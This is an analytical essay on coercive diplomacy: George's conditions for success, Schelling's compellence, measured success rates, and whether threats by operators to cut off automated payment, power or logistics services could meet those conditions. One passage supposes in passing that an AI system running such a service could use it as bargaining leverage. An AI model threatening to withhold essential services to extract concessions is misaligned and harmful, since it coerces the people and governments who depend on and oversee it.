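# The conditions for successful coercive diplomacy, and whether threats to cut off automated services could meet them

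## Coercive diplomacy, the conditions for its success, and the threat to stop a service

Coercive diplomacy is the attempt by one party, the coercer, to persuade another, the target, to stop or undo something it has already begun, by threatening to punish it if it does not. The coercer may add a small, demonstrative use of force, but it does not try to defeat the target, which can still refuse and must be persuaded not to. Statesmen have used coercive diplomacy for centuries, often by issuing ultimata. The political scientist Alexander George set out to turn their practice into a theory that policy makers could use. *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George, Hall and Simons, 1971) compared three American attempts, in Laos, Cuba and Vietnam, and listed eight conditions that seemed to favor success. The second edition (George and Simons, 1994) covered seven cases and revised the list.

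In all seven cases the United States was the coercer, alone or leading a coalition, and in most of them armed force backed the demand. But a coercer can also threaten to stop a service it runs, such as a payment system, the dispatch of electric power or the software that routes freight. A target that cannot quickly replace the service may have good reason to give way. Whether George's conditions can hold for such a threat is not obvious, and the answer depends partly on distinctions that people often blur in everyday speech.

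### Brute force, deterrence, compellence and blackmail

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasts taking what one wants with making someone give it. Brute force can achieve only what needs no cooperation. In Schelling's example, a person can overpower a horse and drag it to the trough, whatever it wants, but cannot drag it into drinking. Coercion works on the target's wants and fears, so it can in principle obtain anything the target is able to do. Unlike brute force, it requires that the target be better off complying than refusing, given the threatened penalty, and that the target know this.

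Coercion also divides according to what the target has to do. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep a target from starting something. A driver who parks across a lane deters others from using it, since the car stays still and a collision happens only if someone else chooses to drive on. Compellence, a term Schelling coined in *The Art of Commitment*, is a threat meant to make the target act. The coercer usually has to move first and keep up the pressure until the target responds. In Schelling's everyday example, a landlord who wants a tenant out turns off the water and electricity and waits for the tenant to leave, instead of removing the family and its furniture by force.

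Schelling's term "compellence" covers a landlord's threat against a tenant who has stopped paying rent as well as one against a tenant who has paid faithfully but stands in the way of a richer one. George wanted separate terms for these two cases. He kept "coercive diplomacy" for defensive threats, which respond to something the target has already done. A library that threatens to fine a borrower unless an overdue book is returned is using coercive diplomacy on a small scale. He used "blackmail" for offensive threats, which make a victim give up something of value, and the 1971 edition compares this to a robber whose victim hands over the money peacefully. George also thought "compellence" implied heavy reliance on threats alone, and he wanted to leave room for persuasion, concessions and compromise.

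George and Simons distinguish three increasingly demanding aims of coercive diplomacy. The coercer may want the target to stop short of its goal, to undo what it has accomplished, or to change its own government. George thought the third aim stretched the concept to its limits, because it is hard to call such a demand defensive. He also held that force belongs to coercive diplomacy only when it is "exemplary", meaning just enough to show resolve and make the threat of more force believable. Exemplary action need not involve firing a shot, as when President Kennedy ordered American civilian advisers in Laos to put on their uniforms during the crisis there in April 1961.

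Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, criticizes the line between defense and offense because the parties will seldom agree on who is defending. A state that has recently lost territory, for instance, often still treats the old border as the status quo, so its neighbor's defense of the new border feels like a further loss. Levy also argues that George's conditions apply to aggressors as well as to defenders. His example is Hitler's diplomacy in the 1930s, which made a series of specific, limited demands, each backed by a tacit or explicit ultimatum and some accompanied by an assurance that no more would follow. On this view, blackmail is harder than coercive diplomacy because the victim faces a loss and the coercer can claim little legitimacy, but the same factors determine whether either succeeds. Levy seems right about the factors, but George's distinction is still useful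 because who is defending affects how hard each side will hold out and how outsiders will react to the threat.

### The coercer's four choices

George began with an abstract model of coercive diplomacy, in which a threat succeeds if the target finds it credible and potent enough to make compliance worthwhile. To turn the model into a strategy for a given crisis, the coercer has to fill what George called four empty boxes.

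The demand comes first because it shapes the motivation of both sides. A larger demand makes the target resist more strongly. The demand also determines how much the coercer has at stake. A coercer that asks only for what it vitally needs will be more willing to accept losses than one whose demand goes beyond its important interests.

The coercer also decides how much urgency to create. It may set a deadline, signal through alerts and deployments that time is short, or apply no time pressure because it judges that haste would be dangerous. It then chooses what punishment to threaten and how to make the threat believable. Both words and actions convey the threat, and they can conflict, as when a coercer weakens its warning of severe penalties by leaving its forces idle.

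The last of the coercer's four choices is the inducement, something of value that the target will receive for complying. It can range from a trivial face-saving concession to a large side payment that settles the dispute, and a hard-pressed coercer may rely more on the inducement than on the threat. Inducements, like threats, must be credible. The coercer can change any of the four choices during a crisis, and coercers commonly strengthen or weaken their demands or add an inducement.

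George distinguishes four variants of the strategy, which differ in how the boxes are filled. The starkest is the ultimatum, which consists of a specific demand, a time limit, and a threat of punishment for noncompliance. The United Nations coalition against Iraq issued one in November 1990, giving Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. A tacit ultimatum leaves one or more of these parts unspoken and conveys them through actions, as the American oil embargo on Japan did in 1941.

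In the gradual turning of the screw, the coercer announces from the start that pressure will rise step by step, then raises it without setting a deadline. The Security Council's economic sanctions on Iraq in the months before the ultimatum came close to this pattern. In try-and-see, the mildest variant, the coercer makes a demand, takes one step or issues one threat, and waits for the effect before deciding whether to do more. George classed the Clinton administration's first moves over Bosnia, in early 1993, as try-and-see. The administration demanded access for humanitarian aid and acceptance of a peace plan, and alluded to air power without committing to use it.

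In practice the variants overlap, and governments sometimes move from one to another unintentionally. An ultimatum is formally the strongest, but George and Simons warn against ranking the variants by likely success. A firm deadline for meeting an impossible demand may be less effective than a mild threat backing a small demand.

### The conditions that favor success

The text of the 1994 edition discusses eight conditions for successful coercive diplomacy. The table that summarizes the seven cases has nine rows because it splits the condition of adequate domestic and international support in two. George and Simons deliberately say that the conditions "favor" success, because no condition is sufficient by itself and they hesitate to call more than a very few necessary. They also hold that skill can exploit favorable conditions but cannot make up for their absence.

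Most of the conditions that matter in judging a threat to cut off a service fall under five headings: asymmetry of motivation, clear demands, a sense of urgency, fear of unacceptable escalation, and room for the target to yield without humiliation. The nine rows relate to these headings as follows.

| Row in the 1994 table | What it means | Heading it falls under |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of objective | The coercer knows what it wants and asks for it consistently | Clear demands |
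| Strong motivation | The coercer cares enough to accept the costs and risks | Asymmetry of motivation |
| Asymmetry of motivation | The target believes that the coercer cares more than it does | Asymmetry of motivation |
| Sense of urgency | The target believes that it must respond soon | Sense of urgency |
| Strong leadership | Leaders control their own officials and forces | None |
| Domestic support | The coercer's public and legislature back the policy | None |
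| International support | Other states back the policy, or at least tolerate it | None |
| Fear of unacceptable escalation | The target expects worse than compliance if it refuses | Fear of unacceptable escalation |
| Clarity of terms | Both sides know how the crisis will end and how to verify it | Clear demands; room to yield |

Three rows fall outside the five headings. They mostly concern conditions within the coercing state, which affect the target indirectly by making a threat look more or less likely to last. Leadership also matters on the target's side, because a target must be able to deliver what it promises. In 1962 Khrushchev controlled the captains of the ships carrying missiles to Cuba, whereas the Japanese government of 1941 had only loose control over its commanders in China. A government that cannot control its own forces may fail to meet a demand, however frightened its ministers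 are.

Room to yield matters a good deal but has no row of its own. George's scheme covers it in three places. The first is the inducement, which can be as small as a concession that lets the target save face. The second is the terms of settlement, because precise terms protect a target that yields from a coercer that later interprets the bargain more broadly or demands more. The third is the discussion of an ultimatum's risks. One risk George and Simons list is that the target will reject the ultimatum because accepting it would be humiliating, dishonorable or politically ruinous, and they think this was probably part of why Saddam Hussein refused in 1991.

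George and Simons single out four of the nine conditions in the table as the most significant. Three require the target to believe that the coercer is more strongly motivated than it is, that time is short, and that refusal will bring an escalation it cannot accept. The fourth is clarity about the terms of settlement. Only their two clear successes, Laos and Cuba, displayed all four. Because three of these conditions depend on the target's beliefs, a coercer can think it has met them and still fail. A company that is fully resolved to shut down a service has not met the condition about escalation if its customer assumes it is bluffing.

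### From armed threats to cutoffs

The 1971 list included "usable military options", but the second edition dropped this condition. George and Simons explain that some of their newer cases, and a historical survey of ultimata in the same volume, had shown that a coercer can sometimes apply pressure by nonmilitary means. They wanted a list that would be relevant to any situation in which someone might contemplate coercive diplomacy. The new list still had eight conditions because it added strong leadership. It also widened domestic support to include support abroad. This revision is the justification for applying the list to a threat that involves no force, but only a modest one, because all the cases behind the list are confrontations between governments, and in most of them the target also had to consider possible bombing or invasion.

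The requirement behind the old condition is also worth keeping, even though the condition itself was removed. George and colleagues had distinguished gross capabilities from usable options. The United States could do enormous damage to almost anyone, but in a crisis a president needed measures that would achieve a particular purpose in a controlled and discriminating way. The same test applies to someone who controls a service. An operator that can only switch off service to a whole region, including its own customers and allies, has a large capability but perhaps no usable option.

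Schelling had already described a cutoff that worked. In June 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle were occupying the Aosta Valley, a province in northern Italy that they meant to annex, and had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the valley, instead of trying to force the French out. They depended entirely on those supplies, and they left. For Schelling, the advantage of such pressure is that it gives the target nothing to shoot at. The damage from withholding supplies builds slowly, and results as much from the target's refusal to yield as from the coercer's persistence.

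A service-denial threat is a threat by whoever controls an essential service to stop or degrade it unless the target meets a demand. A cutoff is the act of carrying out that threat, in whole or in part. The most relevant services are those that run with little human labor and depend on whoever controls the machines or models, such as payments, power dispatch, logistics, and software. Automation can concentrate the power to make the threat, because fewer people are needed to carry out a decision to stop the service, but it does not change the threat's logic.

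The target of a threat to stop a service cannot easily switch to another provider when the service is a network hub. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, start from the observation that economic networks tend to grow lopsided. New participants join the nodes that already have the most connections, a service gains value with every additional user, and the organizations at the center learn faster than those at the edge. Most traffic therefore comes to run through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks instruct one another to move money. Leaving a hub is hard for any single user unless many others leave at the same time, so a rival has to coordinate the move as well as offer a better service.

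Businesses built these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a state with authority over one can turn it to other uses. Farrell and Newman call the power to limit or penalize others' use of a hub the "chokepoint effect", and the power to read what passes through it the "panopticon effect". The chokepoint effect differs from two older ideas. Market power rests on the size of a country's own market, to which it can refuse entry. Bilateral dependence arises when one country buys a good from another and has no substitute supplier. A chokepoint instead lets its holder cut a target off from third parties that would willingly keep dealing with it. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have had no presence in the United States but had to reckon with American control over the financial network they all used.

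Controlling a hub is not enough to cut others off from it. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States and its allies could cut others off from financial messaging as long as they agreed among themselves, but on the internet the United States had comparable reach and lacked the domestic institutions to demand that anyone be cut out. Some services also have no chokepoint. If many suppliers sell an interchangeable commodity and need no common infrastructure, a buyer can switch to another supplier.

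Farrell and Newman write about states. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the condition more broadly, as one in which "an actor" can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That wording does not exclude a company or an AI system that has come to run the service. A chokepoint makes a service-denial threat much stronger because it lengthens the substitution time, the period a target needs to replace the lost service. But a chokepoint is not strictly necessary, as de Gaulle's dependence on a single supplier shows.

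The target of a cutoff will naturally look for a substitute. When the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin in 1948, the Western powers supplied the city by air rather than force the roads open or respond with threats. The airlift was inadequate at first, but it improved enough to break the blockade. George and colleagues classify this as a separate strategy, a test of capabilities. They note that once the airlift worked, the Soviet leaders had to choose between a risky escalation and defeat.

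Suppose that an operator runs the automated payment system on which a small country relies for wages, pensions and shopping, and threatens to switch it off. If the threat is meant to keep the government from seizing the operator's data center, it is deterrence. If the government seized the data center last month and the operator wants it back, the threat is coercive diplomacy. If the operator demands a power station it has never owned, the threat is blackmail. The cutoff and the suffering would be the same in each case. The operator's intent also determines whether an actual shutdown is coercive. If it stops payments so that the government cannot pay its army, and does not care what the government then decides, it is using something close to brute force rather than coercion. If it stops them only to punish the seizure, and demands nothing, it is carrying out a reprisal.

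### When the target yields: a worked illustration

In the version where the government has seized the data center and the operator wants it back, the government has two options, and each involves some loss. The comparison below uses invented numbers, in arbitrary units of loss, to put Schelling's and George's arguments into symbols.

If the government complies, it bears the cost of the demand, D, which includes any humiliation as well as the value of the building. It receives the inducement, B, if the operator offers one. It also runs a chance, q, that the operator will come back with further demands, which would cost it F. And there is some chance, r, that the operator will cut off the service even though the government has done as it was told, which would bring the loss L. The expected cost of complying is therefore D − B + qF + rL. If the government defies the threat, it keeps the data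 center and faces the same loss L with probability p, so that the expected cost of defiance is pL. It yields when complying costs less. Moving rL to the other side gives the compliance inequality:

D − B + qF < (p − r)L

The baseline values, and the point at which each would tip the decision if the others stayed put, are these.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Cost of meeting the demand | 30 | 38 |
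| B | Value of the inducement | 0 | None; any inducement helps |
| q | Chance of further demands after compliance | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| F | Cost of those further demands | 40 | About 67 |
| L | Loss from a cutoff | 100 | 84 |
| p | Chance of a cutoff after defiance | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| r | Chance of a cutoff after compliance | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The left side is 30 − 0 + 0.3 × 40 = 42, and the right side is (0.6 − 0.1) × 100 = 50. Since 42 is less than 50, the government gives the data center back. The margin is narrow, even though the threatened loss is more than three times the cost of the demand.

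The government's doubts about the operator's good faith account for much of the missing margin. If it were certain that compliance would end the matter, q and r would both be zero, and it would be comparing 30 with 60. Its fear of new demands adds 12 to the left side, and its fear of being punished even if it complies takes 10 from the right. An assurance is a stated or implied promise that a target which complies will face neither new demands nor punishment, and Schelling insists that every coercive threat needs one. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it also means that whoever stops will be safe. When p and r are equal, the right side is zero however terrible the cutoff would be, because the government's choice no longer affects whether the cutoff happens.

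George attached two cautions to his abstract model, and they apply at least as much to the inequality. The model assumes a rational opponent who takes in the relevant information and weighs it correctly, but real leaders miss signals, and their beliefs affect how they interpret the ones they notice. George therefore told policy makers to replace the general assumption with a specific picture of how their opponent reasons. That picture can also be wrong. American officials, for example, misjudged Saddam Hussein when they expected him to seek a compromise once he faced a credible threat of war. In the inequality, p, q and r stand for what the target believes, which may have little to do with what the coercer intends.

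A government is also made up of people with different interests. Schelling notes that the people most sensitive to a threat may not be the ones in authority, and that those in authority may have little to save by yielding. In the example, pensioners and shopkeepers would bear most of L, while D might fall on a minister whose career depended on the seizure. Adding L and D together as if one person bore both can give a result that matches no cabinet member's own assessment.

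Another caution is that George thought it practically impossible to predict the outcome of a crisis. One would have to measure the size of the demand, the strength of the target's reluctance and the force of the threat as the target sees it, and know how these combine in that situation. He noted that nobody had managed this for deterrence. He also warned against using the model to explain failures after the fact. One can always say that a failed threat was not credible or potent enough, which in the notation above means lowering p or L until the inequality fails, but this reasoning is circular. Explaining the outcome requires evidence of how the two sides reached their decisions. To learn when threats work in general, George compared past cases.

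## How often coercive diplomacy works

Of the seven American attempts at coercive diplomacy that George and Simons compared, two clearly succeeded, three clearly failed and two had ambiguous results. In Laos in 1961–62, the communist side accepted a cease-fire and negotiations over a neutral government, and in 1962 the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba. Japan in 1941, North Vietnam in 1965 and Iraq in 1990–91 all refused the American demands. Libya stayed quiet for several months after American air strikes in 1986, but it is hard to know how much influence Libya had over the terrorist groups that the United States wanted it to abandon. In Nicaragua, the Reagan administration's support for the contra rebels against the Sandinista government had some effect on the eventual settlement, but so did many factors outside American control.

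The table shows these outcomes alongside how clear the coercer's objective was and whether the four conditions that George and Simons rank highest were present. The entries follow their discussion of each case. "No" means that a factor was absent or its presence was doubtful, and a dash means that they do not assess it.

| Case | Outcome | Clear objective | Target believes coercer cares more | Sense of urgency | Fear of unacceptable escalation | Clear terms of settlement |
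|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laos, 1961–62 | Success | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cuba, 1962 | Success | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, 1941 | Failure | Yes | No | Yes | Oil embargo already in force | No |
| Vietnam, 1965 | Failure | No | No | No | No | No |
| Iraq, 1990–91 | Failure | Yes | No | No | No | – |
| Libya, 1986 | Ambiguous | – | No | No | For a time | No |
| Nicaragua, 1980s | Ambiguous | No | No | No | No | No |

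Only the two successes clearly had more than one of the four highest-ranked conditions. The type of demand did not distinguish successes from failures. Demands to stop an action worked in Laos but failed in Vietnam, and demands to undo an action already taken worked in Cuba but failed against Japan and Iraq.

In the Gulf crisis, the conditions on the coercer's side were close to ideal. President Bush had a clear objective, strong motivation, firm leadership, and unusually strong support at home and abroad. But Saddam Hussein did not hold the beliefs that a target must hold for coercive diplomacy to work. He apparently believed that Arab politics and Islamic feeling would break up the coalition, and he underestimated its cohesion, its ability to fight on the ground, or both.

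### Jakobsen's ideal policy

Jakobsen (2007), in *Coercive Diplomacy*, lists 37 exchanges between 1990 and 2005 in which Western states used explicit threats, sanctions or limited force against military aggression, terrorism, or programs to build weapons of mass destruction. An exchange is one round of demand and response, so the war in Bosnia accounts for seven. Only five exchanges ended in lasting success. Haiti's military rulers stepped down in 1994, and by 2003 Libya had agreed to end its weapons programs and its support for terrorism. Jakobsen calls these two successes "cheap" because the coercers did not use force, and calls the three in which they did, in Bosnia in 1995, Iraqi Kurdistan in 1996 and Kosovo in 1999, "costly".

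Jakobsen argues that coercive diplomacy against such committed opponents will fail unless it has four elements, which he calls the ideal policy. The coercer must credibly threaten to defeat the opponent, or deny it its objectives, quickly and with little loss to itself. It must also set a deadline, credibly assure the opponent that it won't make further demands, and offer an inducement. The threat has to be this strong because an opponent that has resorted to aggression or terrorism probably thinks its vital interests are at stake. The deadline shows that the coercer is serious and limits stalling, while the assurances and the inducement build trust and make it easier for the opponent to comply.

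Coercers carried out the whole policy in six of the exchanges over aggression, and again in 2001, when the United States pressed Pakistan to stop supporting the Taliban. All seven attempts brought at least temporary compliance. Going by the measures Jakobsen lists for each exchange, three of the seven successes lasted (Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo). The other 30 exchanges produced only two lasting successes.

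The Iraqi and Libyan cases refute the strict claim that coercive diplomacy must fail without the ideal policy. Iraq pulled back from Kurdistan in 1996 after the United States fired 44 cruise missiles and widened a no-fly zone, and Jakobsen records no deadline, inducement or assurance. Libya gave way under sanctions and implicit threats of force, combined with inducements and assurances but no deadline. Jakobsen says only that the cases "generally" bear out his expectation.

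The full policy's perfect record should also be discounted somewhat, because part of its success may be due to the circumstances in which governments use it. Jakobsen observes that Western governments whose own security is not at risk make credible threats only when they expect to win with few casualties. They are therefore more likely to use the full policy in cases that already favor them.

### Why the success rates differ

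Another often quoted figure, 32 percent, comes from *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (Art and Cronin 2003), a collection of case studies of American attempts after the Cold War. *Playing Poker with a Committee* (Burgess 2007) cites it as the book's aggregate success rate. *Hollow Threats* (Schore 2015) cites the preceding page of the book for a different count, four successes in 16 cases, or 25 percent. Both figures can be right only if the 32 percent rests on a different set of cases. The book has seven case-study chapters, some covering several attempts, and its publisher refers to "no fewer than eight cases". Norton's (2004) review of the book reports the conclusion more loosely, as failure two times out of three, which is safer to repeat than either percentage. Second-hand counts in this field are often unreliable, and *Hollow Threats* also credits George and Simons with six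 clear cases when they had five.

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers a much larger set of 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change the status quo and threatened military force if it refused. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41 percent. *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy* (Sweijs) covers 87 ultimata from 1920 to 2020 and reports compliance in almost half. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020) covers more than 100 incidents between 1991 and 2018 in which the United States used coercion, which failed as often as it succeeded. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser) reports a 30 percent success rate for threats to use nuclear weapons, but from only ten threats.

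In recent summaries, coercive diplomacy succeeds about a third of the time. Pauly and Weiss (2025) give compellence a historical success rate of 35 percent in *How Coercive Diplomacy Works*, and Pauly writes in *The Art of Coercion* that strong states prevail only a third of the time.

| Study | What it counts | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakobsen | 37 Western exchanges, 1990–2005 | Lasting compliance without full-scale force | 14% |
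| George and Simons | 7 American attempts, 1941–91 | A clear success for the strategy | 29% |
| Downes and Glaser | 10 nuclear threats since 1945 | Plausible success | 30% |
| Sechser | 210 military threats, 1918–2001 | Full compliance | 41% |
| Sweijs | 87 ultimata, 1920–2020 | Compliance | Almost half |
| Stimson Center | Over 100 American incidents, 1991–2018 | Success of the coercive effort | About half |

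Much of the spread comes from how each scholar defines success. Jakobsen records five lasting successes and ten exchanges in which the target complied for a while and then resumed defying the coercer. Counting both gives 15 out of 37, or 41 percent, the same as Sechser's rate. The match is partly coincidence, since the two lists cover different kinds of threat, but it shows that the success rate depends heavily on whether compliance has to last.

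Scholars also disagree about how much force a success may involve. Art and Cronin's book treats the Kosovo air campaign of 1999 as a failure of coercive diplomacy. Norton doubts this because NATO chose some targets for their psychological effect and kept increasing the pressure without quite going to war. Jakobsen considers the campaign a success because Serbia could still have fought on when it gave in. Scholars even dispute who coerced whom in the North Korean nuclear crisis of 1993–94. Jakobsen sees a temporary success for the West, but William Drennan, in a chapter of Art and Cronin's book that Norton finds compelling, argues that North Korea was the successful coercer.

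Splitting a conflict into rounds lowers the success rate, because a coercer that fails several times before succeeding adds several failures to the count. Jakobsen counts 21 exchanges over aggression in eight conflicts. Four exchanges and four conflicts ended in lasting success, which is 19 percent of the exchanges but 50 percent of the conflicts. Sechser also counts a new episode each time a state issues a new threat of force, so the disputes over German reparations after the First World War appear several times. When a state threatens two targets at once, as the Soviet Union did with Britain and France over Suez in 1956, he counts two episodes.

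The definition of a threat matters too. Sechser requires an explicit demand and leaves out threats made in wartime or against rebels and terrorists. Jakobsen includes those threats and counts attempts to coerce Al Qaida among his failures. Sweijs counts only ultimata that threaten violence. The definition changes the number of cases most in research on nuclear coercion. According to Downes and Glaser, one influential study counted 79 pairs of states in crises where at least one side had nuclear weapons, whether or not anyone threatened to use them.

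Some threats in these counts were never meant to work. Norton notes that leaders may use coercive diplomacy only to convince their public that they tried everything before going to war. Sechser deliberately keeps such threats in his data because their insincerity is often obvious only afterwards, and because dropping them would remove evidence about why some targets suspect a bluff and others do not.

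It is also unclear whether a success rate of one third is poor. A government deciding whether to make a threat needs to compare it with negotiating, fighting or doing nothing, and scholars have seldom measured how often those succeed. Even a threat with a one-in-three chance of success may be worth making if it demands little of the coercer and a refusal would do the coercer little harm.

### Sanctions and the missing cases

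Almost all of these threats involved armed force. The closest statistical evidence on threats to withhold something comes from research on economic sanctions. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott surveyed the use of sanctions up to 1990 and judged 34 percent of cases successful, falling to 24 percent for sanctions imposed after 1973. They scored each case from one to four on how far the coercer achieved its goal and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success. A case could therefore qualify even if military force had also played a part.

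The political scientist Robert Pape objected that this method credited sanctions with what force had achieved. He reexamined the 40 claimed successes and accepted only five, which brought the success rate below 5 percent. He attributed 18 of the others to force, found no real concession in eight, excluded six because they were trade disputes or otherwise outside his definition, and thought three impossible to judge. Elliott replied that she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions help, usually in combination with other measures, while Pape was asking whether sanctions can replace force.

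The 34 percent figure is relevant to a government that controls a payment hub and also has an army, because such a government can use a cutoff as one pressure among several. Pape's question applies to a company that can threaten only the loss of its service.

Jakobsen's cases give some support to Pape. In four of the exchanges, the coercers used sanctions with no military threat: against Serbia over Slovenia and Croatia in 1991–92, and in the first two rounds against Haiti's military rulers. Coercion failed in all four. The coercers got what they asked for in Slovenia and Croatia, but Jakobsen does not think coercion was the reason. Haiti's rulers left only in the third round, when the United States credibly threatened to use force and also offered inducements and assurances. Four exchanges are very few, and Jakobsen describes the sanctions in the first Haitian round as ineffective, so these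 cases may be weak evidence about a cutoff that does severe damage.

Drezner argues that figures like these understate what economic coercion can do. A target that expects to give in once sanctions begin to hurt does better to give in beforehand and avoid the damage. The most effective threats are therefore never carried out, so a dataset made up mostly of imposed sanctions omits them and is left with the targets that had decided they could hold out.

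An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that operators of payment systems privately threaten 100 governments. Fifty give way at once, and the operators drop the threat against another 20. They cut off the remaining 30, and nine of those then yield. A researcher who knows only about the cutoffs will report a success rate of 30 percent, though the threats worked in 59 cases out of 100. But dropped threats are missing from the record too. If only 15 governments had given way at once and the operators had dropped 55 threats, the true rate would be 24 percent, and the researcher's figure would be too high. Drezner's argument convincingly explains why the figures are biased, but correcting them requires a count of all the threats that were never carried out, including the ones that were dropped.

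Selection also affects which disputes lead to a threat. Jakobsen points out that fear of a military response deters most states from aggression, terrorism or building forbidden weapons. Governments that go ahead anyway have accepted the risk, usually because they think something vital is at stake, so coercive diplomacy starts with the opponents that deterrence failed to stop. Downes and Glaser extend the argument to the crisis itself. Both sides can see much of each other's strength and interests from the start, and those in a weak position tend to drop out early. The remaining opponents are well matched, so what was visible beforehand no longer predicts who will win. The outcome depends on what each side learns during the crisis about how much the other cares.

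This may help to explain a surprising result in Sechser's data. Coercers that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded in 36 percent of episodes, while those that spent less succeeded in 60 percent. Coercers with nuclear weapons facing targets without them succeeded in only 18 percent, against 46 percent for all the others. A weak state may issue a threat only when it has good reason to expect success, whereas a strong one can risk making threats over matters it cares little about. Sechser has also suggested that a strong coercer gives the target more reason to protect its reputation. His percentages do not control for other differences between the episodes, so they cannot establish which explanation is right, or that weakness itself helps.

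### George's list as a theory

Seven cases are too few to show which of George's conditions matter. None of them clearly had just two or three of the four highest-ranked conditions, so they can't show whether success requires all four. The two successes were also alike in other ways. In both, Kennedy was the coercer and Khrushchev led the main opposing power, and the crises were about eighteen months apart. Kennedy also offered substantial inducements both times, while Iraq, Libya and Nicaragua were offered little or nothing. The inducements, or both leaders' desire for better relations, could explain the two successes instead.

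One of the four conditions, a sense of urgency, depends on the coercer's choice of method. George and Simons say that by definition only an ultimatum, explicit or tacit, creates it. The attempts against Vietnam, Libya and Nicaragua used milder variants, so they could not have met all four conditions, whatever the targets believed. George and Simons doubt that success requires an ultimatum, but say they cannot settle the question from their cases.

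Another weakness is that the scholars who judged whether each condition was present already knew how the crisis had ended. This is most likely to distort their judgments of the three conditions that consist of the target's beliefs, because it is natural to conclude that an opponent feared escalation if it backed down and did not if it held out. Good records of what the target's leaders were thinking can prevent this circular reasoning, but George and Simons say they lack such evidence for Saddam Hussein. George himself warned against circular explanations of failure, and his warning applies to his own list too. He and Simons come close to ignoring it when they write that a failure is more likely to mean that the situation was wrong for the strategy than that the government handled it badly. No failure could count against that claim unless someone can identify a wrong situation in advance.

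Their cautious wording also makes their list hard to test. They say only that the conditions "favor" success, so a threat that fails with most of them present, or succeeds without them, does not refute the list. Jakobsen's claim is easier to test because he predicted certain failure without his ideal policy. The Libyan and Kurdish cases show that his prediction was, strictly speaking, wrong.

George and Simons say they were looking for conditional generalizations about what helps or hinders coercive diplomacy, not a law that predicts its outcome. They argue that a systematic comparison can draw something useful from each of the seven crises because all were attempts at the same strategy, as opposed to appeasement, deterrence or war, even though historians are right that every crisis is unique. They ask when a policy maker can reasonably choose coercive diplomacy, and accept that a reasonable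 choice may still fail for reasons outside anyone's control. They add that leaders in a crisis will use historical analogies anyway, and that knowing how much the cases differ may stop them from relying on a bad one.

This defense holds when the list is used for diagnosis. A government learns something important when it finds that its opponent cares more about the dispute than it does and sees no reason to hurry, even if nobody can turn that finding into a probability. Later research gives the list some support. Norton reports that Art and Cronin's book ends with six guidelines for policy makers, four of which come from George, and that its new cases reconfirm them. However, the book's contributors also knew the outcomes when they wrote. Milošević (2024), in *Coercive Diplomacy as a Strategy of Conflict Resolution*, applies six criteria, most of them George's, to Iraq, Haiti, Libya and Afghanistan,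 but still complains that the theory has no firm criteria for success. In a stricter test, scholars would judge the conditions from evidence dated before the outcome and include disputes in which the coercer considered a threat but decided against it.

### Applying the rates to a cutoff

All of these studies examine coercion by governments, so their figures are not the probability that a threat to cut off an automated service will work. Sanctions are the nearest comparison, but they usually restrict goods the target can get elsewhere, and their effects often take months to build. An automated payment system can stop within minutes and may take a year to replace. The sanctions record may therefore understate the power of a cutoff if the service would take a long time to replace, or overstate it if another provider is ready.

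The rates also cannot be used as p, the chance of a cutoff after defiance, in the compliance inequality. A success rate of 35 percent describes how often targets gave way, which depends on all the terms of the inequality. An operator could be almost certain to carry out its threat and still fail because it demanded too much.

Even a rough success rate cannot be calculated for threats made by companies. Software providers will often warn customers of suspension privately, and neither side has much reason to publicize the threat if the customer gives way or the provider backs down. Most cases that become public will be those in which the service actually stopped, so the bias Drezner describes is likely to be worse than it is for sanctions between states.

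The armed cases are a better guide to two ways a cutoff could disappoint the coercer. First, a severe loss may provoke the target instead of persuading it. Of George and Simons's seven attempts, only the American oil embargo on Japan relied mainly on withholding something the target could not do without. Japan's leaders chose a war they knew was very risky rather than give up their ambitions for lack of fuel.

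Compliance also may not last. In ten of the 15 exchanges in which Jakobsen's targets gave way, they later went back to defying the coercer. A government that returns a seized data center under threat of losing its payment system could do the same. It would also have a strong reason to build a second payment system in the meantime, because it could then seize the data center again without fear of a cutoff.

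## Asymmetry of motivation

An asymmetry of motivation favors the coercer when the target believes that the coercer cares more about the matter in dispute than the target does. George used "motivation" to cover what each side thinks it has at stake, how important it considers those interests, and what losses and risks it will accept to protect them. Because the condition depends on what the target believes, even a fully determined coercer can fail to meet it.

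According to George and Simons, Saddam Hussein expected Western governments to negotiate a settlement to the Gulf crisis that left Iraq the leading power in the region. North Vietnam's leaders similarly saw the American bombing of early 1965 as an attempt to strengthen Washington's bargaining position, and did not think the United States was committed to persevering.

The more powerful side in a conflict is often the less motivated one. In *On Death Ground*, Haun (2010) studied conflicts in which one state could threaten the other's survival but not the reverse. The stronger state in such a conflict has only limited interests at stake, while the weaker may be willing to suffer more because its survival may be at stake.

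Dependence is also different from motivation, because it is about what a target would lose if a service stopped, whatever the dispute. A hospital depends on its electricity supplier equally whether the supplier wants an overdue bill paid or wants the hospital's land, but it will resist much harder to keep the land. The asymmetry of motivation can therefore favor the same coercer on one demand but not on another.

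Asymmetry of motivation affects two terms in the compliance inequality. One is D, the burden of meeting the demand, which is low when the target cares little about what it has to give up. The other is p, the chance of a cutoff after defiance, which the target will judge to be higher if it thinks the coercer has a lot at stake. Dependence enters separately, through the loss L.

### Two ways to create the asymmetry

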